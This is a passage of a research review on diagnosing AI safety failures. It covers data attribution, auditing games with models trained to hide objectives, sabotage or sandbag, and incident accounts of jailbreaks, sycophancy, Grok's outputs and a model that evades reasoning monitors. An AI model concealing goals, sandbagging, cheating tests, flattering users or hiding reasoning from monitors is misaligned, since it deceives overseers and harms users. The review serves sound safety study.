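The ranking clearly helped when the researchers rewrote answers as refusals, but it hardly mattered when they rewrote them as compliance. In the latter case, random examples weakened safety on this test almost as much as the highest-ranked ones, and more than the lowest-ranked ones. On some other safety tests, the selected examples had a larger effect than random ones.

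The best repair also had a cost. On XSTest, which checks for excessive refusals, the model's score fell from 0.516 to 0.252. (It fell to the same value after the most damaging rewrite as compliance, so this score must reflect other problems as well.)

These results don't show that the selected examples caused the original failures. Deleting examples tests that, because it only removes what they taught. Rewriting them also teaches the model something new, and training it to refuse a question can help even if the old answer had little effect. Much the same applies to switching the preferred answers in OLMo 2, which removed the original preference and trained the opposite one. An influence ranking can therefore help repair a model even if it hasn't identified the cause of the failures.

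The weak effect of deletion seems to conflict with the bad-advice study, where removing examples changed misalignment as predicted. The share of data removed and the type of dataset may explain the difference. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a narrow dataset in which every example taught bad advice, whereas Luo and colleagues removed a fortieth of a broad one, where other examples could easily have had the same effect as those removed. Developers' own training data is usually more like the broad dataset, so the weak effect is probably a better guide to what deletion would do there.

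Luo's team also found more agreement within a model family. The two OLMo 2 models shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But 15.2% of the examples at the bottom of Gemma's ranking were at the top of the smaller OLMo model's, about six times the share expected by chance. The same example can apparently support a behaviour in one model and weaken it in another. Even so, the smallest model's rankings were generally better than chance for choosing which examples to rewrite for the other three models.

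### When attribution methods disagree

Rankings can also differ between methods applied to the same model. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five tasks and used each method to score 1,000 training documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models.

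Methods from the same family usually represented the documents in similar ways, but their full rankings agreed only moderately. Agreement between families was low, with a negligible correlation between gradient and embedding methods. This pattern was fairly stable across models and tasks. Kowal and colleagues found a similar split on a smaller scale. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions both use gradients, but their correlation was only 0.37–0.45 on three of the datasets and lower on the fourth.

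Schoenegger and Roth suggest that overall correlation may be too strict a test, since someone choosing data often needs to know only which of two documents matters more. They therefore tried to predict which document in a pair one method would choose from the other method's scores. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Simple gradient methods predicted the choices of a Hessian-based method well, although their full rankings were almost uncorrelated with its ranking. These results are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the predictor fits a separate weight for each output and the weight can be negative. Two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore also score well.

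The methods disagree partly because they count different things as similar. The researchers inspected 60 comparisons by hand and found that a word-matching method often picked documents with the same prompt template. Several other methods grouped safety refusals with unrelated statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. Both kinds of document teach the model to give a standard response instead of solving a task. That grouping could give someone tracing a failed refusal a useful clue about how the model learned to refuse, or it could fill the top of the list with irrelevant examples.

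Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. They chose not to retrain the models without the top-ranked documents, so their comparison shows how much the methods disagree but not which is right.

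## Planted causes: how often human and AI auditors find them

Neither Schoenegger and Roth nor Xiao and Aranguri could check their rankings against a known answer. To measure how often a diagnosis is correct, someone has to plant a flaw in a model, keep it secret and ask investigators to find it. Researchers call this an auditing game.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, describes the best-known auditing game. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models instead of doing what people want. They taught it 52 invented biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then trained it to hide the objective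 when questioned. Building this model took several months.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model through an API and failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the paper's lead authors, told VentureBeat that such audits take human teams a few days.

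The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team lacked it. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, it would be the API team a quarter of the time. Three successes out of three is also a small sample, since three teams with only a 37% chance each would all succeed about one time in 20.

One technique exposed the objective by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The concealment training had covered only the assistant's side of the conversation, and the simulated user sometimes revealed the objective. This technique doesn't require access to the weights, but it does require more control over the conversation's format than an ordinary chat window offers. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the model was considering its objective, even during innocuous questions.

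### Agents attempt the same audit

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In an example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent used these tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. The main problem was that agents fixated on their early hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings in a further round of investigation.

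Extra attempts alone could produce an increase of this size. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs will succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time. But someone still has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones, and extra runs help less when agents make the same mistakes.

Even 42% is lower than the success rate of the three human teams with similar access. Anthropic used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model, although the researchers took steps to limit this effect. They warn against drawing firm conclusions about which tools would help people, because the agents had some problems that people wouldn't have, such as losing track of a long investigation.

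Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to the agents' success. In the human game, teams had the weights and data together, so we can't tell how much each helped.

### Interpretability tools in AuditBench

A single planted objective could happen to suit a particular tool, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. It planted each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. One method trained the model to imitate answers that revealed nothing. The other, KTO, also trained it away from answers that confessed.

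The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten predictions, and an automatic judge counted the attempt as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. This is a lenient test, since an investigator of a real failure would have to work out which of the ten was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three tools that don't use the target model's internals raised this rate. The best, at 58.0%, had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Similar help with sampling the user's messages gave 53.2%, and help with choosing the first words of the target's answers gave 51.6%.

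The effect of interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The table gives the average change for five tools compared with chat alone.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Change in success rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Imitation | About 0 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
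| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

Each row covers 14 models, so the average change across all 56 is close to zero. Much of the poor result comes from one tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty. The model often produced false confessions, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The other four tools average about 38–39%, slightly above chat alone.

Individual tools helped in some cases. In models trained on documents and then by imitation, the agent detected hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, in eight with sparse-autoencoder features, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But two of the tools that only sample text each led to detection in 15.

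Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often didn't reach a correct answer even when useful evidence was available. Sometimes it didn't use a tool, sometimes a noisy tool distracted it from questions it would otherwise have asked, and sometimes it didn't draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For example, when the model cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, the autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. They say this gap between evidence and answers may narrow as agents become more capable.

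AuditBench did not give agents a way to search the training data, so the human teams' advantage in Anthropic's game could have come largely from their access to it. The game planted a behaviour through documents that described it, a method AuditBench adopted. If the sample the teams received included such documents, a search could have found one that stated the answer. A developer tracing a jailbreak will rarely have such documents to find. The preference pairs behind OLMo 2's failure contained crude requests and compliant answers, but no description of the problem they would cause.

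### What people add

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person and an agent together. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless models for comparison. The agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, scores, and summary reports. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, then had two hours to sort them.

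Bowman classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would do one time in 32. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging the scores obscured this evidence, partly because even the harmless models misbehaved in odd ways. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

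This is good evidence that a person can recover information that an automatic summary loses. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler sabotage would be much harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder test with models that hid their abilities. The human team classified only one of five models correctly, or two of five when it could also train the models.

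None of these games compares people with a particular attribution tool to similar people without it. Such studies seem scarce. The six experts who tried JailbreakLens gave their opinions of it, but nobody scored their diagnoses. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the first study its researchers know of that tested with people whether autoencoder features are useful for a practical task. Its abstract mentions two user studies, but they concern features found while training models to play the strategy game Diplomacy. For training data attribution, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) included a survey with human participants.

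A direct test would give matched groups of human supervisors the same failed model, provide only one group with an attribution tool, and score both on the cause they named. Until someone runs this test, the claim that attribution tools help human supervisors is mostly an inference from experiments with AI agents.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test explanations of naturally occurring behaviour. An agent reads a model's answers to real users' prompts and picks out something unexpected. It then edits the prompt in 5–15 ways and samples new answers to see which edits change the behaviour.

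In one example, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of values a short function could return. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although "max" didn't set the maximum. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. A complete investigation costs about $1–2.

The results of these edits provide correct answers to test against, so nobody has to plant a flaw. Karvonen and colleagues showed a conversation and a proposed edit to another AI model, the predictor, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by 15 or less. They left out results between those limits.

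The researchers then let the predictor use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of these improved on the predictions it made from the conversation alone, for either of the two models under investigation. The result was the same with predictors from three model families, and after an AI agent had worked overnight to improve how the predictor used the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, citing work by Karvonen and colleagues, concludes that making such tools clearly useful to agents is still an open challenge.

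Karvonen and colleagues suggest that similar tools did better on planted flaws because narrow training often leaves a concept in the model's activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. For example, if researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for concepts that are active as the answer begins and ignore any that the conversation mentions, which makes the secret word stand out among those left.

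When the cause of a natural behaviour is in the prompt, it doesn't stand out in this way. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The tool that writes descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

Many jailbreaks have the same structure, since the wrapper is part of the prompt and the investigator must find which part of it matters. In one natural behaviour that was close to a jailbreak, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight. The agent edited the prompt, without using the model's internals, and traced the behaviour to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

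However, the experiment tested only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Their result is therefore not evidence against the patching studies of role-play jailbreaks or against LOCA. They also selected behaviours that a clean edit could explain, whereas a fluent jailbreak may contain several phrases that would each work alone. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead studied natural failures by tracing why a model preferred a wrong token to a correct one. This was informative in some cases but not others.

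### How far a planted flaw resembles a jailbreak

Narrow training leaves traces that may make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) report in *How to train your model organism* that the training can also make them harder to find. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted flaw.) They applied the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into likely output words, to 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. The lens revealed more about the quirks in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool that fails on a model badly damaged by training might therefore work on a normal one.

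Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by blending the flawed model's weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

Here W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the flawed one and q is between 0 and 1. The flaw has its full strength at q = 1 and disappears at q = 0. A value in between gives a more natural model with a weaker flaw, though even a perfectly natural-looking model would still have a flaw that somebody designed.

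The auditors' task also differs from tracing a jailbreak. In these games, much of the work is discovering what is wrong with a model that may be trying to hide it. Someone investigating a jailbreak has the considerable advantage of already having the prompt and the harmful answer. But the games mostly end once the auditor has identified the problem, which is where a jailbreak investigation starts. An AuditBench agent succeeds by naming the behaviour, and Bowman succeeded by deciding which models were saboteurs. Neither had to identify the component or training examples responsible.

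The 58.0% in AuditBench therefore doesn't measure how often an agent could find the root cause of a jailbreak. The rate could be higher for finding the trigger, since anyone can edit a known prompt and run it again. It is probably much lower for finding the training examples responsible, because AuditBench's agents never attempted this and a natural failure may not come from a small set of examples.

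Researchers could get a more relevant figure by planting a jailbreak. They could take a large set of ordinary training data, add examples that make a particular wrapper work, and confirm that the wrapper fails on a model trained without them. Investigators would receive the jailbroken model, the prompt and all the data, and would have to identify the added examples. Planting several sets, each sufficient by itself, would make the test harder and probably more realistic. Removing only one set might not fix the model, as in the bad-advice study by Paulo and colleagues, where the examples left in the data were enough to cause the failure.

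## Deployed products: what developers' own investigations traced

Developers who investigate their own products have evidence that outside auditors lack, including all the training data, the scores that answers received during training, and records of how people use the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in detail one such investigation, into why OpenAI's models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI traced the behavior most of the way from the product's output to a signal used in training. Because the failure was harmless, OpenAI could publish the steps without helping anyone misuse a model.

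### From a verbal habit to a reward signal

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting levels, so the words could still have been rare, and it says the increased use did not look especially alarming.

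Staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations the words came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model. One personality, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

This showed where the habit was strongest, but not what had caused it. Nerdy's system prompt, which sets up the personality before a conversation starts, asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. That could produce some mentions of goblins without any special training. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more about fantasy games.

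OpenAI suspected training because the habit had grown from one model to the next. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task is a good control because it rules out the possibility that some tasks both prompt mentions of goblins and earn high scores. But the answers probably differed in more than one word. A playful answer is more likely to mention a goblin, and it should also get a higher score from a signal that rewards playfulness. The signal may therefore have rewarded playful writing in general, and goblins only because they appeared in it. Training would spread goblins in either case, but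 if playfulness was being rewarded, other creatures might soon spread too after a developer stopped rewarding only the word "goblin".

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't obviously explain why the model mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. As an invented example, mentions might rise from 20 to 60 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.2 to 0.6 without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it. This is plausible, but any other change in training that favoured creature words everywhere would also make both rates rise together.

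OpenAI then describes a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. When developers reused the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model became even more likely to produce it. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The data could therefore have spread the tic, but the search doesn't show how much of the increase it caused.

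OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This is the only suspected cause for which OpenAI reports what happened after removal. However, OpenAI removed a prompt and didn't change the model's training. If the former Nerdy conversations had become like all the others, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds, whether or not a reward signal had favoured goblins. The drop confirms that the prompt was a trigger, but it doesn't test whether the reward signal was the root cause, as OpenAI proposed.

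GPT-5.5 provides better evidence of a cause in training. It had already started training when OpenAI found the reward signal. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, which had triggered the habit, yet mentions rose again compared with GPT-5.4. However, the two models differed in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

Employees noticed the creatures as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentions of listed creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders could compare its behavior with and without it.

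For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. It doesn't report how a model trained after these changes behaved. Even if the goblins disappeared, nobody could tell which change had done it, because OpenAI made both. Three experiments would test the untested parts of the explanation, and OpenAI reports none of them:

| Claim | Experiment | New training needed? |
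|---|---|---|
| The reward signal favoured creature words | Replace "goblin" with an ordinary word in saved answers and score them again | No |
| Rewarding Nerdy answers spread the habit to other settings | Repeat reinforcement learning without the Nerdy reward | Yes |
| Reused answers strengthened the habit | Repeat fine-tuning without the creature examples | Yes |

The rescoring experiment would cost little, but the others could be very expensive on a large model, and few companies would pay for a training run just to learn more about a model's references to goblins. Smaller models might be enough for a first test, as they were when Xiao and Aranguri retrained OLMo 2 on altered preference data.

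OpenAI also doesn't explain why the signal favored creatures so strongly. People designed it to encourage a personality, and the instructions or examples they gave it may explain the preference. If so, OpenAI's investigation ended one step before the earliest factor it could have changed.

A developer could use the same method on some jailbreaks. If a model sometimes complied with a wrapped harmful request during training and sometimes refused it, the developer could compare the scores of the two groups of answers to see whether any reward signal favoured compliance. This would be harder than searching for a word, because someone has to judge which answers are harmful. The method also wouldn't work for a jailbreak unlike anything the model saw in training, because there would be no scored answers to compare.

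Tracing a cause can also be slow. About four months passed between the first clear sign and the retirement of Nerdy, and OpenAI had already begun training its next model by the time it found the cause. A slow trace can still be useful, but it may come too late for the next model.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

OpenAI had less success tracing a more serious failure the year before. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

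The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings may have made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

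Restoring the old version was a good counterfactual test of the update as a whole, but it removed every change at once. OpenAI does not report training a version of the update without the new feedback signal. To test every combination of even three changes, OpenAI would have needed six models besides the old version and the full update.

The claim that the changes did their damage in combination is weaker than it sounds, because one change might have been enough to cause the whole problem. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually, but it had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time, so the individual tests could easily have missed it. The combined update also did generally well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

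OpenAI's planned fixes didn't depend on knowing which change was responsible. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to build more guardrails. In the longer account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before future launches.

### Instructions to Grok

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic comments in July 2025. This failure is closer to a jailbreak than the goblin and flattery cases because users' posts helped trigger it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update late on 7 July accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's system. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

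xAI went further and named the lines it held responsible, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. xAI says that these lines made Grok put engaging the user above its core values. In particular, the instruction about tone led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

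xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find these lines. An ablation here presumably means removing a line and running the same posts again. Neither OpenAI account describes testing suspected causes individually like this. But xAI's explanation doesn't include the number of posts tested or the rates of harmful replies with and without each line, so readers can't tell whether one line was sufficient or all three were needed.

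The explanation also covers only part of the causal chain. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different instruction, which xAI had added to Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend and which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a role. Both sets of instructions could have contributed, and a model with different training might have followed them without praising Hitler or attacking anyone. xAI could test this by giving several models the same instructions and threads.

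xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. These repairs make it less likely that the same lines will return by accident. As xAI describes them, they don't change how the model would respond if a user wrote similar instructions.

### Why the US government's order took Claude Fable 5 offline

The best-documented jailbreak of a current product is from June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as its restricted Mythos 5 but had stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

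Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the reason in more detail. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The less capable models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration.

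Fable 5 has several layers of protection. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic sets these classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic says the reported jailbreak got only requests within this margin past the classifiers.

If that is right, an investigator who looked for a broken refusal inside Fable 5 would have looked in the wrong place. The model answered a request it could reasonably answer, and the unexpected behaviour came from a classifier that should have blocked the request. In a layered product, investigators have to find out which layer failed before they use patching or an attribution graph on any of them.

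Anthropic doesn't explain why the classifier missed the technique. The wording may have been unlike anything in its training data, or the request's score may have fallen just below the threshold for blocking, and each would need a different fix. Anthropic responded by training an improved classifier on the behaviour in the report. The new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

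Anthropic is also drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of offensive task it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could obtain it

A developer could score a jailbreak on all four without knowing why it works. The number of tasks comes closest to indicating the cause, since a jailbreak that works on many different tasks may exploit a general weakness. But it could also work by triggering several separate weaknesses.

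### What the system cards report

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's safety tests, when they release a major model. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers because the model was better at cybersecurity. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same finding and another temporary widening of the margin. It also breaks some results down by topic. In long conversations, for example, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Investigators can use these results to decide where to look, but neither summary names a cause for any jailbreak.

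Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. If they are, many of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary. This helps in understanding the classifiers' errors, but it doesn't explain why a jailbreak succeeded.

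OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its jailbreak tests more fully. One test used a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harms. Attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so Astra's advantage over its predecessors may be smaller on new attacks. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data.

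In another test, attackers could read the model's answers and adapt over several turns. Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would withstand 100 in a row only about 37% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra again did better than earlier models. These attackers were quite different from those used in training, so the improvement is reasonable evidence that Astra's resistance extends beyond familiar attacks.

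OpenAI attributes Astra's results to new robustness training, but the card's section on jailbreaks doesn't compare Astra with a version that lacked the training. The section gives refusal rates but doesn't explain why the remaining attacks succeed.

In a post on its preparations for Astra, OpenAI says that it added activation classifiers, which use information from inside the model, to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber abuse. It says it also improved its protection against jailbreaks found by automated attackers. Like the probes in earlier studies, such classifiers can recognize a pattern that accompanies misuse without showing what produced it.

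None of these disclosures traces a jailbreak to a cause in the model's internals or training data. Anthropic's researchers did trace part of a jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they were studying a method and chose the prompt themselves. Developers may also know more than they publish. A precise account of why a jailbreak works could help someone write another, while explaining where the goblins came from carries little risk. The lack of a published cause is therefore only weak evidence that developers haven't found one, but it leaves outsiders with no diagnosis to check.

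### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can give an investigator an early clue. Yong and Bach's models, for example, reasoned that a user had a harmless purpose and then complied with a harmful request. But OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade monitors that read this reasoning when testers push it to.

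This deprives investigators of one of the easiest ways to distinguish between possible causes. Suppose Astra gives a harmful answer and its reasoning contains nothing suspicious. It may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm without mentioning it in its reasoning. Training on more examples of harmful requests might help with the first problem but not the second. To tell which occurred, an investigator would have to examine Astra's activations, which outsiders can't do.

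An excuse that does appear in the reasoning is a useful lead, but the investigator still has to test it. One way is to delete the excuse and let the model continue from there. If the model then refuses, the excuse probably mattered. If it still complies, the excuse may have only justified an answer that was already likely.

Less revealing reasoning can also distort a developer's measurements. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on internal coding tasks and counted about 53% fewer flags for more serious misalignment than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the models' written reasoning, some of the difference could reflect what Astra leaves out of its reasoning. A second count based only on the models' actions would help show how much.

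## Repair without diagnosis: does either make a model moderately aligned?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their products harder to jailbreak without publicly explaining why the attacks worked. If these repairs last, it is unclear why anyone should spend months looking for causes.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) provide the most direct evidence on this question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents repair ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, sycophancy and deception.

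### Ten failures and a search for repairs

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see each other's scores before trying again, and had up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

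Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when repairs are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If it leaves even one benchmark unimproved, it scores zero.

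For jailbreaks, the benchmarks covered optimized suffixes, role-play personas and reworded requests. The researchers hid another benchmark, with a different family of jailbreaks, from the agents. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When an AI auditor tried to provoke the failures in conversation, the selected methods worked on almost every one.

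The repaired models may be less useful, though. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but its sample sizes meant that only a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear damage. Instruction-following scores fell after the repairs for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them, including jailbreaks.

Repairs also needed varied tests, because an investigator could mistake success on one benchmark for a successful repair. In a follow-up on jailbreaks, three teams of agents each worked on a single benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on that benchmark, but the teams' winning methods made almost no difference on average on three other benchmarks.

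### Twenty-eight researchers against 150 attempts

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't test or revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

This is weak evidence that the agents' ideas were better. Their result on each failure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas. If all the ideas came from the same distribution, the agents would still win on a given failure about 97% of the time, and on all seven about 82% of the time. The score is also a geometric mean, so a first draft that neglects one benchmark scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

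Chen and colleagues acknowledge both the lack of revision and the advantage of taking the best of many attempts. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks and refine the methods agents find. They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs without one.

The comparison does show that searching is cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour in API fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960 in API fees, plus the GPUs, while one researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200. At that price, a developer might reasonably try 150 repairs before paying anyone to find out what went wrong.

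### Did the repairs depend on a cause?

None of the repairs required tracing the failure to particular training examples, and explanations did not affect the scores. But part of the agents' literature survey covered why each failure arises, and the agents had to explain this in every short paper before training the model. A monitor checked that the code matched the description, but nobody tested whether the explanation was correct.

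The methods for repairing jailbreaks combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction. They rely on knowing how models refuse, but not on knowing why a given jailbreak stops a model from refusing. The patching studies showed that changing a component can change a behavior even if that component wasn't the original cause.

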